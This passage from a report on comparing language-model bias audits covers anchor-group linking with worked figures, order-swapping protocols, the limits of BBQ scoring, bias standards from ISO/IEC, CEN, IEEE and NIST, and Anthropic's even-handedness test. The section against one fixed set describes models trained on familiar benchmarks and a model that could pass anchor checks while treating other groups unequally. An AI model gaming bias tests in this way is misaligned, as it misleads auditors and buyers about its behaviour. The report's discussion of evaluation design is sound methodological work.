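| Kenyans (anchor) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Peruvians (anchor) | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0.21 |
| Norwegians | −0.30 | none | none |
| Vietnamese | none | 0.35 | 0.84 |

1. Check the anchors before linking anything. Kenyans lead Peruvians by 0.40 in the first audit and 0.38 in the second, which gives odds of 1.49 and 1.46 to 1. The researchers should use the model's direct answers for this check, because fitted scores also depend on the other groups in the pool.
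2. Decide whether the two figures agree closely enough. With 400 direct answers in each audit, each gap has a standard error of about 0.10. The difference between the gaps is 0.02, and its 90% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.25. If the researchers had set a tolerance of 0.30 in advance, the anchors pass.
3. Work out the shift. Kenyans score 0.50 higher in the first audit than in the second, and Peruvians score 0.48 higher. Adding the average, 0.49, to every score in the second audit puts both audits on one scale.
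4. Compare the groups that never met. Vietnamese score 1.14 above Norwegians, so the model should pick them about 76% of the time. If the model is still available, a few hundred direct questions will test this prediction.

Suppose that Peruvians had scored 0.55 in the second audit, with everything else the same. Linking the audits through Kenyans would put Vietnamese 1.15 above Norwegians, but linking them through Peruvians would put Vietnamese only 0.30 above. These gaps correspond to odds of 3.2 to 1 and 1.35 to 1. Nothing in the data shows which is right, so the researchers should not link the audits. With only one anchor, they would have published one of these figures without knowing that the other anchor gave a different result.

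The gap between the two anchors might also have the same direction in both audits but different sizes, such as 0.40 in the first and 0.80 in the second. Perhaps the second prompt makes all the model's choices more decisive, in which case halving the second audit's scores would put them on the same scale as the first's. But rescaling can make the gap between any two anchors match if both audits rank them in the same order, so the researchers need a third anchor to check the result.

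Linking assumes that differences between the audits affect the anchors and the other groups in the same way. This is more plausible when the anchors resemble the groups of interest, so two nationalities are poor anchors for a link between religions. The method compares groups within one model, so researchers who want to compare two models have to give both the same prompts.

### Swapping, repeating and reading the probabilities

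Audits are easier to compare if each one first removes the effects of layout and random variation. Mozo Quesada and colleagues propose a protocol for decision models, which, like Jev, return a probability for each option instead of text:

1. Ask each multiple-choice question twice, with two of the options swapped.
2. Ask each yes-or-no comparison twice, with the two sentences reversed.
3. Repeat the run to find out how much the answers vary by themselves.
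4. Record the probability of every option, not only the chosen one.

The test covered twelve models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and collected 1,638,000 decisions. Swapping two options never changed the answers of the model Von, but it changed up to 72.6% of the answers from the small Qwen3.5-0.8B, depending on the subject. Repeating the run in a different random order changed 0.52% of answers overall, so random variation cannot explain most of the changes.

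The yes-or-no questions asked whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B almost always said yes, so it identified the stereotypical sentence with a probability of 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. An audit that used only one order would have found either near-certain recognition of stereotypes or near-certain denial, depending on the order. The average, about 0.50, is the kind of misleading even split that Won and colleagues warned about, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues also publish the gap between the two orders.

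The fourth step matters for models that often decline to answer. BBQ includes questions with too little information, where "unknown" is the right answer. For these questions, its official score multiplies how strongly a model's other answers lean toward stereotypes by the share of questions it got wrong. A model that answers "unknown" 99.5% of the time, as Jev did, can score at most 0.5 out of 100, even if all its other answers follow the stereotype. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, Jev correctly abstained, but it gave the judge a probability of 36% and the cook 0%.

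In all eleven BBQ categories, Jev showed more stereotyping when scored on its probabilities than when scored on its choices. The difference was small, at most 4.7 points. The other five decision models tested this way showed about the same bias, or less, when scored on probabilities. Five of the thirteen setups exposed no probabilities, so this comparison isn't always possible.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues recommend that audits swap the order of options by default and that buyers require models whose answers don't depend on that order. The first recommendation is well supported and easy to follow. But the protocol doesn't help researchers choose groups, labels or a baseline. It takes those from existing benchmarks, which are in English and centre on the United States. One of them, BBQ, also uses templates written for the models of 2022.

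### What existing standards settle

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, suggests that users choose the demographic characteristics, the fairness metrics and the largest acceptable difference, or "delta", before testing. The metrics it defines require equality between all groups, so they need no reference group, but they don't specify which groups to include. Since the largest gap tends to grow with the number of groups, a developer can make any delta easier to meet by testing fewer groups.

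ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is stricter about procedure. An organisation must set its tolerances before the evaluation, justify them, and document why it chose its metrics. It must also consider "at-risk groups", defined as people whom unwanted bias can harm, including those who belong to several groups at once, but it still decides who they are. The tolerances concern differences in how correct a system's outputs are, so they suit loan predictions better than exchange rates between nationalities, which have no correct value.

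Europe has adopted the second document, but *Standardised bias?*, a critique of European standard-setting, points out that it is a technical specification, not a full standard. The dedicated European standard for the EU's AI Act is still a draft, dated November 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) and says that it covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording gives the companies that sell and use a system a large say in what counts as bias.

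Critics may have little time to change a draft AI standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in consultation, with comments then held over for the next version.

The engineering association IEEE has an active standard on algorithmic bias, 7003-2024, which is free to access (IEEE, 2025). Its published summary covers criteria for selecting validation data and ways to communicate which uses a developer has validated an algorithm for. These are processes for making and explaining choices rather than a common list of groups.

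In the United States, the standards agency NIST is revising its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) notes that the White House has told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Several newer documents deal with measurement in general:

- Draft practices for automated benchmarks aim at valid and reproducible results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026.
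- Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, recommend statistical models that separate differences between test items from differences between AI models. Such an analysis would show whether a tool can rank models at all.
- A draft from August 2026 helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. This may make audits more relevant to each user but harder to compare.
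- In July 2026 NIST also published draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, which could become a home for details of the comparison set.

A test from the AI developer Anthropic comes closest to a fixed comparison set. In November 2025 the company released this automated test of political even-handedness, along with the data, so that other companies could reproduce its results. The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks why the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-insurance law, strengthens health care, and the other asks why the law weakens health care. A model does well if its two answers are equally detailed and engaged.

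Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic still runs the test before each launch and reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

Researchers can use the published prompts to compare models, which none of the general standards allows. But the comparison set has only two sides and the baseline is equal treatment of both, so a model could pass while leaving out other positions, such as those of a small party. Anthropic also trains Claude towards the kind of neutrality that scores well on the test. The 28-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 is probably too large to be an accident of the test, but the 3-point spread among the top three models is weak evidence for ranking them.

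### The case against one fixed set

If every auditor used the same groups, labels and prompts, their results would be easy to compare, but developers could also train their models on that set. A familiar test can reveal little. On BBQ, differences between the ten frontier models accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in scores. Guey and colleagues think developers have mostly trained out the stereotyped answers that BBQ tests for. The models may really have improved, but Hiring and Marked Personas still found bias in them.

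Secret questions offer some protection. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that NIST launched a programme in August 2026 to test models on data their developers can't see. The programme starts with image analysis, not bias. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how the questions are worded.

A fixed set can also fit badly outside the country whose categories it uses. Black, White, Hispanic and Asian are familiar categories in an American audit, but they would miss caste in India and most ethnic divisions in Nigeria. Translating the labels doesn't add the missing groups.

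Comparison sets also become outdated as labels change their associations and new groups become politically important. Tests can become uninformative for some models sooner than for others. BBQ barely separates the frontier models, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues found significant bias in 97 of 143 BBQ scores because many of the smaller models in their study still gave stereotyped answers. The 2024 ISO/IEC specification recommends BBQ for testing generative AI. A buyer who used it on a frontier model would probably get a reassuring result but learn little about the model's behaviour in other tasks.

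These objections apply much less to a small shared core than to a single compulsory set. Researchers could agree on three or four anchor groups for each kind of comparison, add groups that matter locally, and keep some prompts secret until after the audit. A developer could still train a model to treat anchors such as Kenyans and Peruvians equally. The model would then pass that check in every audit, even if its treatment of the anchors no longer matched its treatment of other nationalities. Replacing one anchor at a time would help, as long as researchers test the old and new anchors together once before dropping the old one.

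### A one-page reporting list

An audit that reports the following can be checked, repeated and, where the anchors agree, linked to others.

1. The decision or behaviour the audit is meant to measure, and who will use the result.
2. The exact model version, dates, access route, system prompt, sampling settings and whether reasoning was on.
3. Every group tested, the reason for including it, and the obvious groups left out.
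4. Every label, name or other cue, with evidence that the model recognised the group.
5. The full text of the prompts in every language, including any background information.
6. The option list in each prompt and the item pool for the whole analysis.
7. The rules for ties, refusals and unreadable answers, with the number of each by group.
8. Results for each order of the options, and how much answers changed when the same prompt was repeated.
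9. The reference group and the standard of no bias, stated separately.
10. The gap between every pair of groups, with its direction and margin of error, and the gap expected from chance.
11. For fitted scores or exchange rates, the method, the slopes and the direct answers for each pair.
12. For any ranking of models, the number of items and the reliability of the scores.
13. The anchor groups, their exact wording, and the result of the anchor check for every linked audit.
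14. The registered plan, all departures from it, and a log of trial runs.
15. A file with one row per answer: prompt, groups, labels, order, raw response and, where available, the probability of each option. If some prompts must stay secret, publish a hash of them now and a date for their release.
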